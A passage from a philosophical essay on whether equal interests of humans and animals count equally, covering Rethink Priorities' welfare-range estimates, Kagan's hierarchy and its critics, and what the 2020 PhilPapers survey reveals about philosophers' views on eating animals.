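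The researchers used several models to turn the findings into welfare ranges, then combined the models they trusted most by running large numbers of random simulations. They partly adjusted for the possibility that some species experience more moments per second than humans do, using the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal. Finally, they lowered each estimate to reflect the chance that the animal isn't sentient. Rethink Priorities published the results in January 2023. The table gives them for four vertebrates, with the human range set at 1.

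| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |

The intervals are so wide that the medians could easily mislead. The researchers suspected that fish scored lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists had studied fish less. They were 65% confident that, if these four vertebrates are sentient and hedonism is true, their ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range. The later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, gives average estimates of about 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens and 0.24 for carp.

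The median of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a human's feelings can be at a single moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities multiplies this figure by lifespan to get an individual's total capacity for welfare. For example, an animal with half the human range of intensity that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives for 80.

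Charities would mostly use the ranges to compare improvements in welfare. In a hypothetical example from Rethink Priorities, a hen's range is a tenth of a human's. She is halfway from neutral to her worst possible state in a conventional cage, and a quarter of the way in a cage-free barn. Moving her to the barn for a year would then do as much good as giving a person 0.025 years in full health, so moving 40 such hens would match one healthy human year.

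Fischer states the main result more loosely in *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which he edited. He says that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than the worst human ones, and that differences in capacity for welfare amount to moral weights only under certain controversial assumptions. In Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles*, Singer praises the project as the most daring of its kind he has seen in fifty years. He would not need estimates of these ranges if equal consideration meant equal weight for each individual.

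The main objections concern how much the traits reveal. Reversal learning might show that an animal thinks flexibly without showing how much a burn hurts it. Some kinds of intelligence might make pain easier to bear, for instance by letting a patient understand that the pain will soon stop. Rethink Priorities shares some of these doubts and kept a wide range of traits because it had no independent way to check the answers. The method also ranked bees above salmon, which the researchers found implausible.

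The analysis treated most traits as either present or absent, although parental care, for example, is very different in chickens and humans. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that evidence of a trait's absence is rare, so a critic could suspect that the estimates are too high. The researchers call this a good objection, but answer that they counted missing data against animals, which lowers the estimates, and that scientists have often not looked for the traits.

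Other critics reject the assumptions, including hedonism. If friendship and knowledge make a life better beyond how they feel, humans can gain and lose things that hens can't. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might cut its animal estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a lot on most other theories too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer question a further assumption, that the best states are as far above neutral as the worst are below it. If a fairy offered them an hour of the greatest pleasure they had ever felt, followed by an hour of the greatest pain, they would refuse. They suspect that humans and other animals can feel more intense pain than pleasure. This wouldn't change the estimated ranges, but it could greatly change how much good a reform does. If most of a hen's range lies below neutral, getting her out of a cage helps her more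 than the calculation above suggests.

### A shock and a death

Suppose that a person and a hen each get a ten-second electric shock. The person's welfare range is 100 units, from 50 below neutral to 50 above. Both start at neutral, and we assume the shock takes each of them 40% of the way down to their own worst state. The same voltage might hurt one of them more than the other, as with the slap to the horse and the baby.

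The person feels a pain of 20 units for ten seconds, for a total of 200 units of harm. If the hen has the same range, her shock is as bad, and a unitarian has equal reason to prevent either. If her range is 0.332 of the person's, her pain is 6.6 units and the total harm is about 66.

Now suppose each dies painlessly. The person would have lived another 40 years and the hen another five, each 40% of the way up to their best state. Counting only lost pleasure, the person loses 20 units a year for 40 years, or 800. The hen loses 100 units if her range equals the person's, and about 33 with the narrower range.

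| Harm | Person | Hen, equal range | Hen, range of 0.332 | Hens needed to match the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second shock | 200 | 200 | 66 | 1 or 3 |
| Painless death | 800 | 100 | 33 | 8 or 24 |

The first row is in units of feeling times seconds and the second is in units of feeling times years, so we can't compare the rows. Ryder would reject the last column because it adds up shocks, and Regan would reject it because it adds up deaths.

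The same principle produces every figure in the table, and it doesn't discount the hen's interests because she is a hen. The results differ because the range and the remaining lifespan differ. Anyone who thinks that frustrated plans matter in themselves would add something to the person's 800. If the hen lived in a cage and suffered more than she enjoyed, her death would take no net pleasure from her. A hedonist would then have to say that dying painlessly was good for her, although shocking her would still be bad.

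The person and the hen have equal weight only for the shock, and only if their ranges are the same. That isn't enough to establish premise 3, that equal consideration by itself gives them the same weight. However, the estimates allow near equality for pain. At the 95th percentile for chickens, shocking the hen is nearly nine tenths as bad as shocking the person, while at the 5th percentile, shocking 500 hens would be as bad as shocking the person.

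## Views on which some beings count for more than others

Singer and Regan both thought that harming a hen matters less than harming a person only when the hen loses less. Premise 2 is true only if philosophers in general agree that equally strong interests count equally, whichever sentient being has them. Several prominent philosophers reject this principle, including some who think our treatment of animals is appalling.

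Philosophers disagree about which view is most common, and none of the three works discussed here counted how many philosophers hold each one. Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, writes that many theorists are drawn to the unitarian view, but he doubts that any substantive view in animal ethics has enough support to count as dominant. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, describe the unitarian view as a widespread assumption that authors often leave unstated. Jeff McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, writes that many moral philosophers accept a hierarchy. Some of the difference may arise because Brouwer and van der Deijl were describing the literature on animals, while McMahan was describing moral philosophers generally.

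### Kagan's case for a hierarchy

Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) argues in detail against the unitarian view. His main argument, which is about distribution, starts from the view of many philosophers that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose a person's well-being is at 60 and a mouse's is at 2, and you can raise either by one unit. If the two have the same moral status, you should help the mouse. You should then help the next mouse, and the one after that, since almost any mouse is worse off than almost any person.

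Brouwer and van der Deijl explain that Kagan finds this far too demanding, because people would have to devote nearly all their efforts to improving animals' lives. He gets the same result from principles that favour equality, aim to give everyone enough, or give everyone what they deserve. Kagan wants to avoid conclusions like Crisp's suggestion that justice favours most invertebrates.

Kagan's solution is to weaken an animal's claim in line with its status. One simple way could be to divide each being's well-being by its status before asking who is worse off. If the mouse has a thirtieth of the person's status, its 2 units become 60 and neither has priority. He doesn't settle on a formula, and in the chapter *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes* he points out problems with his own adjustment to the principle of helping the worse off.

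Unitarians can reply by giving up distributive principles, as classical utilitarians do, or by looking for other reasons not to spend everything on mice. Sebo (2019), in *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, points out that we know more about how to help humans, can help them more easily, and have reciprocal relationships with them. Dustin Crummett argues that a modified version of Kagan's argument works equally well against Kagan's own view, and that any answer Kagan gives is available to unitarians too.

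Kagan also has a shorter and more abstract argument:

1. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees.
2. Unless something prevents it, a being with more of these features counts for more.

Therefore people count for more than animals, and some animals count for more than others.

Unitarians can accept the first step and reject the second, because a feature that comes in degrees can qualify a being for moral status without determining how much that being counts. For example, adults differ greatly in how well they understand politics, but each gets one vote. Kagan could reply that equal votes are a practical arrangement with a special justification, and ask what comparable justification there is for giving mice equal weight.

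The features he has in mind are mainly the capacities for well-being and agency, by which he means having preferences and acting on them. People can have deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge than mice can, and they can make more complicated plans. An individual's status depends on how much of these capacities it has, so a dog that somehow learned to write poetry would have the status of a person.

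Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that moral status can be based on agency. Kagan defines desires by the behaviour they tend to produce, and by that definition a thermostat arguably wants the room to be warm. Kagan told them that real beliefs and desires require more complexity than a thermostat has. They were not convinced that anyone could draw a morally important line between levels of complexity.

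### How status changes the weight of a pain

Sebo describes one of Kagan's formulas, which multiplies a being's well-being by its status. In McMahan's illustration, a person has a status of 1 and an animal has a status of 0.5. Suffering of 10 units makes the world worse by 10 if the person feels it and by 5 if the animal does, although it is equally bad for both.

We can apply this to the earlier example of the ten-second shock, which did 200 units of harm to the person and either 200 or about 66 to the hen, depending on her welfare range. The status figures below are invented.

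| Hen's status | Weight of her shock, equal range | Hens needed to match the person | Weight of her shock, range of 0.332 | Hens needed to match the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unitarian) | 200 | 1 | 66 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 33 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 6.6 | 30 |

If we add harms together, harm to enough hens or ants still outweighs harm to one person. Kagan's multiplier contradicts premise 2, but it only raises the number of ants needed.

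Kagan thinks status also affects rights. He imagines Tom, who is stranded on a desert island and can survive only by killing fish. If a fish has the same right to life as a person, it seems Tom must starve, since we don't let people kill one innocent person to save another. Kagan proposes that rights give way when enough is at stake, and that less has to be at stake when the victim has a lower status. He rejects the simpler idea that only people have rights, because many animals have, to some degree, the capacities that plausibly give people rights, such as agency and autonomy.

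Kagan doesn't mean any of this to excuse our current treatment of animals, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He thinks animals count for far more than we ordinarily acknowledge. He admits that his book doesn't contain the argument for these claims, and he thinks that argument would need a finished theory of status. But our treatment of animals could still be a moral horror even if their status is low. Suppose a year in a cage is 10 units worse for a hen than a year in a barn, her status is a tenth of a person's, and cheaper eggs are worth 0.1 units to the person who eats them. Weighted by her status, the hen's loss counts as 1 unit, which is ten times the person's gain.

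### Counting capacities twice

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Nicolas Delon describes Kagan's hierarchy as double-counting. He accepts that we may have stronger obligations to animals with a greater capacity for welfare, but denies that this capacity can also determine how much their interests count. If the hen's welfare range is 0.332 of a person's, her shock is already about a third as bad as the person's. If her status is also 0.332 for the same reason, her shock counts for 22 units, and it takes nine hens' shocks to match the person's.

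*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* treats the two factors as separate, and Kagan could defend himself by insisting that how bad the shock is for the hen is a different question from how much she matters. This defence works better if status depends on agency, because the size of her pain doesn't already reflect how well she can plan. It is weaker if status depends on her capacity for welfare, and Kagan wants status to depend on both.

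Sebo, a unitarian, objects that Kagan's method relies on our reactions to simple cases, such as a choice between a human and a fish, which are the reactions we have most reason to distrust. He says we notice happiness more easily in humans, we favour our own species, and we would have to change nearly everything about how we live if animals mattered more. If Kagan suggested rounding up our estimates to correct for this, the same bias would affect how far we rounded. Sebo thinks a proper correction would entirely close the gap in status between a human and a fish. Xihe Ouyang's *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (2024) also discusses the role of these reactions.

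If greater capacities bring a higher status, beings far more capable than us would count for more than we do. Kagan finds this humbling but acceptable, and Sebo reports that Kagan adds that such beings would still have strong duties to us. Kagan's account of how we have treated animals with lower status than ours makes this a little less reassuring.

### Singer and Kagan on speciesism

In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), Kagan had already defended the idea that people count for more, and argued that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Hopster describes the disagreement in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019). Singer thinks sentience matters morally. Kagan says Singer can ultimately support this only by appealing to intuition, so a speciesist should be equally free to appeal to the intuition that human suffering counts for more. Kagan doesn't think racists and sexists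 can use the same defense, because he thinks their views depend on false factual beliefs.

Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan had misunderstood both his argument and the principle of equal consideration. Hopster sides with Singer, arguing that fairness and non-discrimination support equal consideration, while the speciesist's principle has little support beyond the intuition itself. He adds that a racist could just as well claim that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Hopster also argues that speciesist intuitions benefit the people who have them, so people might have them whether or not they were true. He cites a study finding that people with speciesist attitudes are more likely to be racist, sexist or homophobic, and work by François Jaquet suggesting that meat-eaters come to believe animals matter less to ease their discomfort about eating meat.

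Hopster calls this evidence preliminary, and most of it concerns loyalty to our species. It might not undermine a hierarchy based on capacities, unless the same bias makes that hierarchy seem plausible, as Sebo suspects. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's claim that someone can be a speciesist without being prejudiced. It reports that many philosophers found his argument deeply unsatisfactory and offers a different one.

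Kagan also claimed that most of us aren't speciesists. If we met an alien who could reason and reflect on itself, we would probably give its interests the same weight as ours, which suggests that we care about persons rather than humans. That standard leaves out humans who never become persons because of severe brain damage, so Kagan proposed modal personism, the view that a being gets extra status because it could have been a person. A severely impaired woman could have been a person if her early development had gone differently, but a dog with the same mental abilities could not. Kagan wasn't confident that he could defend the view adequately.

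In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan raised several problems for modal personism. He thinks we are essentially conscious minds, so an infant who is born without most of its brain and never becomes conscious could not have been one of us. Kagan had also restricted the extra status to those who have lost the chance to become persons, so a permanently unconscious infant might have it while a healthy newborn would not.

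In his book, Kagan also counts potential, which helps with the case of the newborn but raises others that McMahan had warned about. A late foetus is closer to becoming a person than a severely impaired adult is, so its interests might matter more. If scientists could alter a dog's genes so that its brain slowly developed a person's abilities, dogs would have the potential too. In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, Smolkin defends what he considers the best version of the view but also raises problems he finds harder to answer.

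Another difficulty is that if status rises steadily with capacity, some ordinary adults have slightly more of it than others. Kagan isn't much troubled by this, because these differences are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For those who are troubled by it, he suggests that moral rules have to suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation. We couldn't reliably use dozens of levels of status, so there should be about half a dozen at most, with all ordinary adults on the same one. In his tentative example, great apes and dolphins come just below people, followed by dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish and most birds, and finally insects and spiders.

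This keeps ordinary adults from being ranked against each other, but people with the most severe impairments might still be on a lower level. Kagan concedes that most of us would find that hard to accept, at least at first, but he accepts it because he finds the alternatives less plausible.

### McMahan on killing and suffering

McMahan accepts a hierarchy but thinks it matters more for killing than for pain. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he gives two accounts of why killing is wrong. For animals and foetuses, the wrongness depends on what he calls their time-relative interests. The strength of a being's interest in surviving depends on how good its future would have been and how strongly its mind connects it to that future, through such things as memory and intention. A foetus has decades ahead but almost no such connection, so its interest in surviving is weak.

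Persons also have an interest in surviving, but McMahan thinks we owe them respect as well, and that this respect doesn't vary with how much life they have left. We think it is as bad to murder someone of 50 as someone of 30, although the younger victim usually loses more.

In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan gives the example of a 20-year-old who will die without an organ transplant. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig with ten years to live or from a man who has a few days left and refuses to consent. The pig has the stronger interest in living, and the man's organ is slightly more likely to work, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig. A unitarian could object to killing the man because killing patients without their consent would make everyone afraid of hospitals. McMahan tries to limit such effects by having the surgeons act in secret and giving the man no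 friends or relatives.

McMahan's account has trouble with the boundary between respect and interests. Children develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that a child lacks the full status of a person one week and has it the next. He therefore also considers a version on which the protections strengthen as psychological capacities increase. He admits that this conflicts with the widely held belief that all humans are morally equal, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

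He is less sure that status affects how much pain matters. He imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or expectations, and suggests that some simple animals may be like this. Its pain gives us a reason to help, but he thinks it makes no difference whether the creature survives or another just like it takes its place. He finds it hard to believe that equal pain in a person gives us no stronger reason to help. If respect for a person doubles the weight of their suffering, 90 units of it would count for 180, outweighing 100 units of the creature's.

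McMahan then recalls having kidney stones, which caused so much pain that he could hardly think. A dog or a chimpanzee could probably feel almost the same pain. If a stranger who could help only him or the animal tossed a coin and the animal won, McMahan doubts that he could honestly complain that he had the higher status. He ends up thinking that an animal's pain matters less than the same pain in a person, but he finds it hard to believe that it matters much less. He therefore rejects premise 2, though his view departs from it much less for pain than for killing.

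### Williams, Diamond and the importance of being human

Kagan and McMahan both base an individual's moral status on that individual's mind. Bernard Williams, the English moral philosopher, thought that someone's being human is itself a reason for other humans to care about them. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he denied that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. He argued that we have to decide what matters from within human life, where we give special concern to human beings.

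Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who rule the earth and conclude, after considering everyone's interests fairly, that they should remove us. He thought we would be entitled to resist and could reasonably ask a human who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on. Critics can answer that people ask the same question in wars between nations, often to silence someone who doubts that their own country is right. Williams thought favoring humans was different from racism because racists usually feel they need a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, while "it's a human being" seems to be a reason on its own. Critics can reply that a prejudice would also seem to need no further reason if nearly everyone shared it. Williams also regarded concern for animals as a proper part of human life, so he didn't think their suffering was unimportant.

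Cora Diamond, a vegetarian herself, objected to the way Singer and Regan argue. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), she pointed out that we don't eat our dead, even when they have died in accidents and their flesh would be good to eat. She didn't think a corpse's interests or capacities could explain this. In her view, part of what we mean by a human being is someone we name, mourn and don't eat, and our duties to one another grow out of such practices. We can also come to see animals as fellow creatures who share our mortality, which she thought was a better reason not to eat them than a comparison of interests.

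Singer could explain how we treat corpses by the feelings of relatives, though most of us would also be horrified if the dead person had no relatives. A more serious difficulty for Diamond is that customs can be unjust. People have built customs around race too, and a critic will ask what makes the customs around humanity better. Diamond can answer that we criticise customs from within, by learning to see someone as a fellow human or an animal as a fellow creature. McMahan and others who think we should treat individuals according to their own characteristics will think this answer depends too much on what a society happens to notice.

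Robert Nozick, reviewing Regan's book in 1983, suggested the more general principle that members of any species may give their own kind extra weight. On this principle, if lions were moral agents, nobody could criticise them for putting other lions first. Giving one's own kind extra weight doesn't have to involve thinking they have a higher moral status. Parents who save their own child from a fire before a stranger's don't think their child matters more morally. Sebo thinks people often mistake their stronger duties to other humans for evidence that humans have a higher status.

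### Moderate hierarchies

In *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals*, Sencerz develops a principle that Donald VanDeVeer proposed in 1979. VanDeVeer sorted interests by how much a being needs what is at stake. Food and freedom from prolonged intense pain are basic interests. An eagle can survive without flying but would be much worse off, so flying is a serious interest. A dog's interest in having toys is peripheral.

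On Sencerz's view, when two beings have similar minds, the more basic interest comes first. When one has much greater mental abilities, we may put its interest ahead of the other's similar interest, and even its serious interest ahead of the other's basic one. But we may never sacrifice a basic interest for a peripheral one. We could destroy an ant colony to build a hospital, but not just to avoid walking around it. If wolves lived on the site, we should move them. Sencerz concludes that factory farming is wrong and that people should eat an almost entirely plant-based diet.

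The principle depends on the claim that mental ability matters as well as how basic the interest is. Sencerz defends the principle as a simple rule for everyday life, and he follows the philosopher R. M. Hare in thinking that we should choose such rules by asking which would do the most good. He argues that persons can gain and lose more pleasure because they remember the past, anticipate the future and share in the lives of others. They may also, he adds, enjoy better kinds of pleasure, as John Stuart Mill thought, and goods such as friendship and beauty.

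A unitarian could accept these reasons for thinking that persons usually have more at stake. Sencerz's everyday rule treats similar interests unequally, but his defence doesn't show that an identical pain matters less in a hen. His view is therefore closer to Singer's than the word "hierarchical" suggests.

Robert Hanna defends a hierarchy with Kantian roots in "Not All Animals Are Equal" (2025). According to *The Ark of Ends* (2025), a sympathetic reply, Hanna thinks that people can bring any animal into Kant's moral community as an "associate member" with a permanent right to life. It seems to follow that two hens with identical minds could have different rights if people had brought in only one of them. *The Ark of Ends* presents the proposal as a welcome sign that philosophers can start from very different theories about animals and reach similar conclusions.

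The table uses a hen as its example because these authors disagree less about hens than about ants. For lives, it shows whether each author thinks a hen's life is worth as much as a person's.

| Author | Does the hen count for her own sake? | Do equal interests count equally? | Are the lives equally valuable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regan | Yes, if she is a subject of a life | Yes, among subjects of a life | No |
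| Sebo | Yes | Yes | Not if the person has more well-being to lose |
| Kagan | Yes | No | No |
| McMahan | Yes | No, though pain may be nearly equal | No |
| Williams | Yes | Not to other humans | Not to other humans |
| Diamond | Yes, as a fellow creature | Rejects this way of asking | Rejects this way of asking |
| Sencerz | Yes | Not in everyday rules | No |
| Carruthers | No | No | No |

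## What the 2020 PhilPapers survey asked and found

Nine authors can't show how opinion divides among philosophers as a whole. The best evidence on that is the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, in which almost 1,800 philosophers answered up to 100 questions. None of the questions listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is about the moral status of animals or whether all sentient beings have equal moral weight. The closest ones are about whether it is permissible to eat animals, whether environmental ethics should be centred on humans, and which general theory of ethics is right. Premise 2 claims that philosophers agree on equal consideration, and we can only infer from these answers whether they do.

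### Who answered

PhilPapers ran the survey online from 15 October to 16 November 2020 and invited 7,685 philosophers. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, it invited all regular faculty in philosophy departments that had at least four members and offered a bachelor's degree. In other countries, it invited only philosophers who had published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

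About 80% of respondents said they worked in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, and more than half worked in the US. The organisers left out questions from non-Western traditions because they couldn't find any that suited a multiple-choice format and were familiar to enough respondents. We can therefore learn little from the results about what, for example, Buddhist or Jain philosophers think we owe to animals.

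Dearnaley's claim was about moral philosophers, but PhilPapers surveyed philosophers in all fields. The most common specialisms were epistemology and metaphysics, with normative ethics third. Many respondents have probably never worked on animal ethics, so their answers are more like those of well-informed outsiders than those of specialists.

Everyone had to answer 40 main questions and ten more, which PhilPapers picked at random from another 60. They could then answer as many of the remaining questions as they liked, and 925 people answered all 100. The questions about eating animals and ethical theory were main questions, but the one about environmental ethics was one of the other 60, so fewer people answered it, and most of those who did had volunteered to answer extra questions.

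### The closest questions

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives two percentages for most answers. The inclusive percentage counts everyone who accepts or leans towards an answer, even if they also endorse another one, so inclusive percentages can add up to more than 100%. The exclusive percentage leaves out people who endorse more than one answer. On ethical theory, 30.6% accept or lean towards consequentialism, but 21.4% endorse it alone, because many philosophers combine theories.

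| Question | Answer | Inclusive | Exclusive | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating animals | Omnivorism | 48.0% | 47.1% | 1,764 |
| | Vegetarianism | 26.5% | 23.9% | |
| | Veganism | 18.4% | 16.5% | |
| Environmental ethics | Non-anthropocentric | 50.7% | 48.8% | 890 |
| | Anthropocentric | 42.2% | 40.4% | |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% | 1,741 |
| | Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% | |
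| | Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% | |

The numbers of respondents leave out people who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about the issue.

The question about food was "is it permissible to eat animals and/or animal products in ordinary circumstances?" The survey's labels describe what respondents think is permissible, not what they eat. Omnivores think it is permissible to eat both animals and animal products, vegetarians only animal products, and vegans neither. The organisers add the vegetarians and vegans together and report that 44.9% reject eating meat. This total counts twice anyone who chose both of those answers, and the published counts suggest that the true figure is about 43%. Philosophers therefore divide almost evenly over meat, with slightly more thinking it permissible.

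Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, invited users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict what share of philosophers would call eating animals and animal products impermissible. Their combined forecast was 42.7%, more than twice the actual 18.4%. Perhaps they were thinking of everyone who rejects meat, in which case they were about right. Otherwise, they overestimated how radical philosophers are about animals, as Dearnaley's informants may also have done.

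The environmental question is harder to interpret. Someone with an anthropocentric view thinks our reasons for protecting nature come from human interests, while someone with a non-anthropocentric view thinks something in nature matters for its own sake. It could be a hen, but it could also be a forest or a species, and we can't tell from the answer how much it matters.

The 42% who chose the anthropocentric answer give some reason to doubt Moret's statement that philosophers universally accept sentience as sufficient for moral patienthood. They don't refute it, because a respondent could easily think that a river matters only for people's sake and still think that hurting a hen wrongs her. Another 253 people skipped this question or felt they didn't know enough to answer it.

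We also can't tell from the answers on ethical theory who accepts equal consideration. Utilitarians are consequentialists who accept it, but other consequentialists can weight each being's welfare by its status, as in Kagan's formula. Regan, who was not a consequentialist, gave equal consideration to subjects of a life.

These answers are more useful for judging whether philosophers accept that moral weights add up, which Dearnaley's argument must assume to get from one ant to 20 quadrillion. Only 31% of philosophers lean towards consequentialism, so most probably don't think we should simply do whatever produces the largest total. The answers to two other survey questions support this. In one, 63.4% of respondents thought one ought to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, and 22.0% would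 push him while 56.0% would not.

Many philosophers thus think that the number of people saved matters, but also that there are things we may not do to one person for the sake of several others. Someone who won't kill one person to save five is unlikely to approve of killing a person to benefit ants. They could still agree that killing the person would increase total welfare, so the footbridge answers are evidence about what philosophers would permit rather than about how they add up welfare.

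In response to a question about what makes a life go well, 12.7% of roughly 970 respondents accepted or leaned towards hedonism, or the closely related view that only experiences matter. Another 53.2% favoured an objective list, which also counts goods such as friendship and knowledge. Many philosophers therefore share the objection to hedonism that critics raised against Rethink Priorities' estimates. This makes it harder to get from equal consideration to equal weight for each individual, as premise 3 requires.

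### Specialists, age and bias

Specialists are more critical of eating meat than other philosophers, but they also disagree among themselves. Among applied ethicists who gave one of the three listed answers, 40.6% accepted omnivorism, compared with 55.1% of other philosophers. Among specialists in normative ethics, 48.7% favoured vegetarianism or veganism, only about four points more than among all respondents.

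Applied ethics includes medicine, business and war, so most of these specialists may know little about animals. We also can't tell whether studying ethics made them more critical, because people who already worry about animals might be more likely to go into applied ethics.

Age makes a clearer difference. When the organisers compared respondents' answers with their years of birth, they found the strongest correlation for veganism, which younger philosophers were more likely to accept. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Women were less likely than men to accept omnivorism, and philosophers of religion were more likely than other philosophers to accept it, but these correlations were weaker, at about 0.15 in size.

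Philosophers may turn against meat as the older ones retire, but younger philosophers could also change their minds as they get older. The question about eating animals was one of ten that PhilPapers added to the main list for 2020, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

The organisers' list of the strongest correlations between answers, which goes down to 0.35, doesn't include the eating question. The correlation between accepting consequentialism and pushing the man off the footbridge is 0.42, so a philosopher's general theory seems to predict their view on the footbridge better than their view on meat. We would expect a stronger connection with meat if consequentialists and deontologists held different theories of how much animals count and their views about meat followed directly from those theories.

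The 23% who completed the survey were not a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the group PhilPapers invited. Specialists in ethics and other kinds of value theory were slightly underrepresented, at 0.89 times their share of the invited group, and women were more underrepresented, at 0.77 times. To correct for this, the organisers estimated each invited philosopher's specialism from their publications and their gender from their first name, then gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups.

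This hardly changed the results on eating animals. Omnivorism fell from 47.5% to 46.9%, vegetarianism rose from 26.2% to 26.8%, and veganism rose from 18.2% to 18.5%. (These percentages are a little lower than the ones in the table because they count people who skipped the question.)

Some enthusiasts chose to answer more than 50 questions, so for the environmental question the organisers also looked separately at people who had received it as one of their compulsory questions. Among this group, support for each answer was about two points lower, so the gap between the two stayed much the same.

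Weighting can only correct for measured differences. If vegans were more likely to take the survey than other philosophers of the same gender and specialism, the figure for veganism is too high. This probably isn't a large problem, since few people would answer at least 50 questions on topics such as free will and vagueness just to give their opinion on eating meat.

### From eating animals to moral weight

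The eating question is not good evidence about premise 2, because some people accept both equal consideration and eating meat, and others reject eating meat without accepting equal consideration. There is, however, a strong argument that anyone who accepts equal consideration should reject most meat.

Suppose a chicken lives for six weeks on a crowded farm and provides eight meals. As in the electric shock example, suppose the person's welfare range is 100 units and the chicken's is about 33. The chicken's worst possible state is then about 17 units below neutral. If she spends her life a quarter of the way down to it, she is about 4 units below neutral for 42 days, which comes to 174 unit-days of suffering. Now suppose each meal gives somebody 5 more units of pleasure for an hour than a meal of beans would have. Over eight meals, that is 40 unit-hours, or about 1.7 unit-days.

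The chicken loses roughly a hundred times as much as the people gain. These figures are invented, except for the estimate of her welfare range, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Anyone who counts equally strong interests equally and thinks most meat comes from farms like this one seems committed to saying that people shouldn't produce it.

However, an omnivore can accept equal consideration in several ways. One is to deny that buying a chicken does any harm, because a supermarket that sells thousands of chickens a week won't order fewer if one customer buys beans instead. The usual reply is that shops order in batches. If a shop orders another crate of 20 whenever it has sold 20, there is a one-in-20 chance that your purchase triggers an order for 20 more chickens, so on average you cause one more to be ordered. Defenders answer that shops throw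 away unsold food and that farmers respond only to large changes in demand, which might make the real chance much smaller. Someone convinced by this could think that chicken farming is terrible but that eating chicken is permissible.

A respondent could also have different farms in mind. If a hen lives well, dies painlessly and would never have existed if nobody wanted to eat her, it is much harder to say what she has lost by being farmed. Many utilitarians think that raising such hens isn't wrong, at least if another happy hen replaces each one that dies. The phrase "in ordinary circumstances" should exclude such farms, since most meat doesn't come from animals that live well. But some respondents could have taken it to mean only that the person eating the meat isn't starving.

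An omnivore could also think that chickens feel very little. At the 5th percentile of Rethink Priorities' estimates, a chicken's range is 0.2 units, and the same calculation gives about 1 unit-day of suffering, which is less than the pleasure of eight meals. Such a person fully accepts equal consideration and disagrees with others only about the facts. Others could have been thinking of oysters, since the question covers all animals at once.

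A more philosophical way out is to distinguish what is permissible from what is best. Most of us think it is permissible to spend money on a holiday when it could have prevented much greater suffering elsewhere, and we don't conclude that other people's pain counts for less than ours. An omnivore could say the same about eating meat. But I don't think the usual limits on this kind of permission help the omnivore much, since many ethicists normally let us refuse to help others but not harm them for our own enjoyment.

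Most omnivores probably don't rely on any of these arguments. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, defends the common assumption that speciesism is pervasive, partly on the grounds that almost everyone treats animals in ways they would never treat other humans. Some philosophers now doubt that speciesism explains this, including Kagan, who thinks most of us favour persons rather than humans. The dispute matters little for premise 2, because someone who gives a hen's pain less weight, whether because she isn't human or because she isn't a person, rejects equal consideration.

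The inference from rejecting meat to accepting equal consideration is much weaker. An animal's suffering can outweigh what people gain from it even if the animal has a low moral status. In the example of the caged hen and the cheaper eggs, the hen's status would have to fall to about a hundredth of a person's before the benefit to people equalled her suffering. A philosopher can therefore believe in a very steep hierarchy and still be a vegan. Sencerz's moderate hierarchy already brings him close to veganism.

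Other vegans don't weigh interests at all. Their reasons may be closer to Diamond's or Kant's, or they may have given up animal products only because of climate change.

The vegetarian answer is a particularly poor sign of equal consideration. A caged laying hen may suffer for more than a year, while a beef cow may spend much of its life in a field. Someone who gave equal weight to equal suffering would often have more reason to avoid the eggs than the beef. Vegetarians who accept eggs may assume that the hens live well, or they may care more about killing than about suffering. Singer's principle doesn't support treating a painless death as worse than a miserable life.

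### How many philosophers could accept equal consideration

Equal consideration is compatible with all three answers, so the survey results alone don't limit the share of philosophers who might accept it. To infer a limit, we have to assume something about how people who accept it would answer.

| Assumption about people who accept equal consideration | Largest possible share of respondents | Smallest possible share |
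|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| They all reject eating meat in ordinary circumstances | 52% | 0% |
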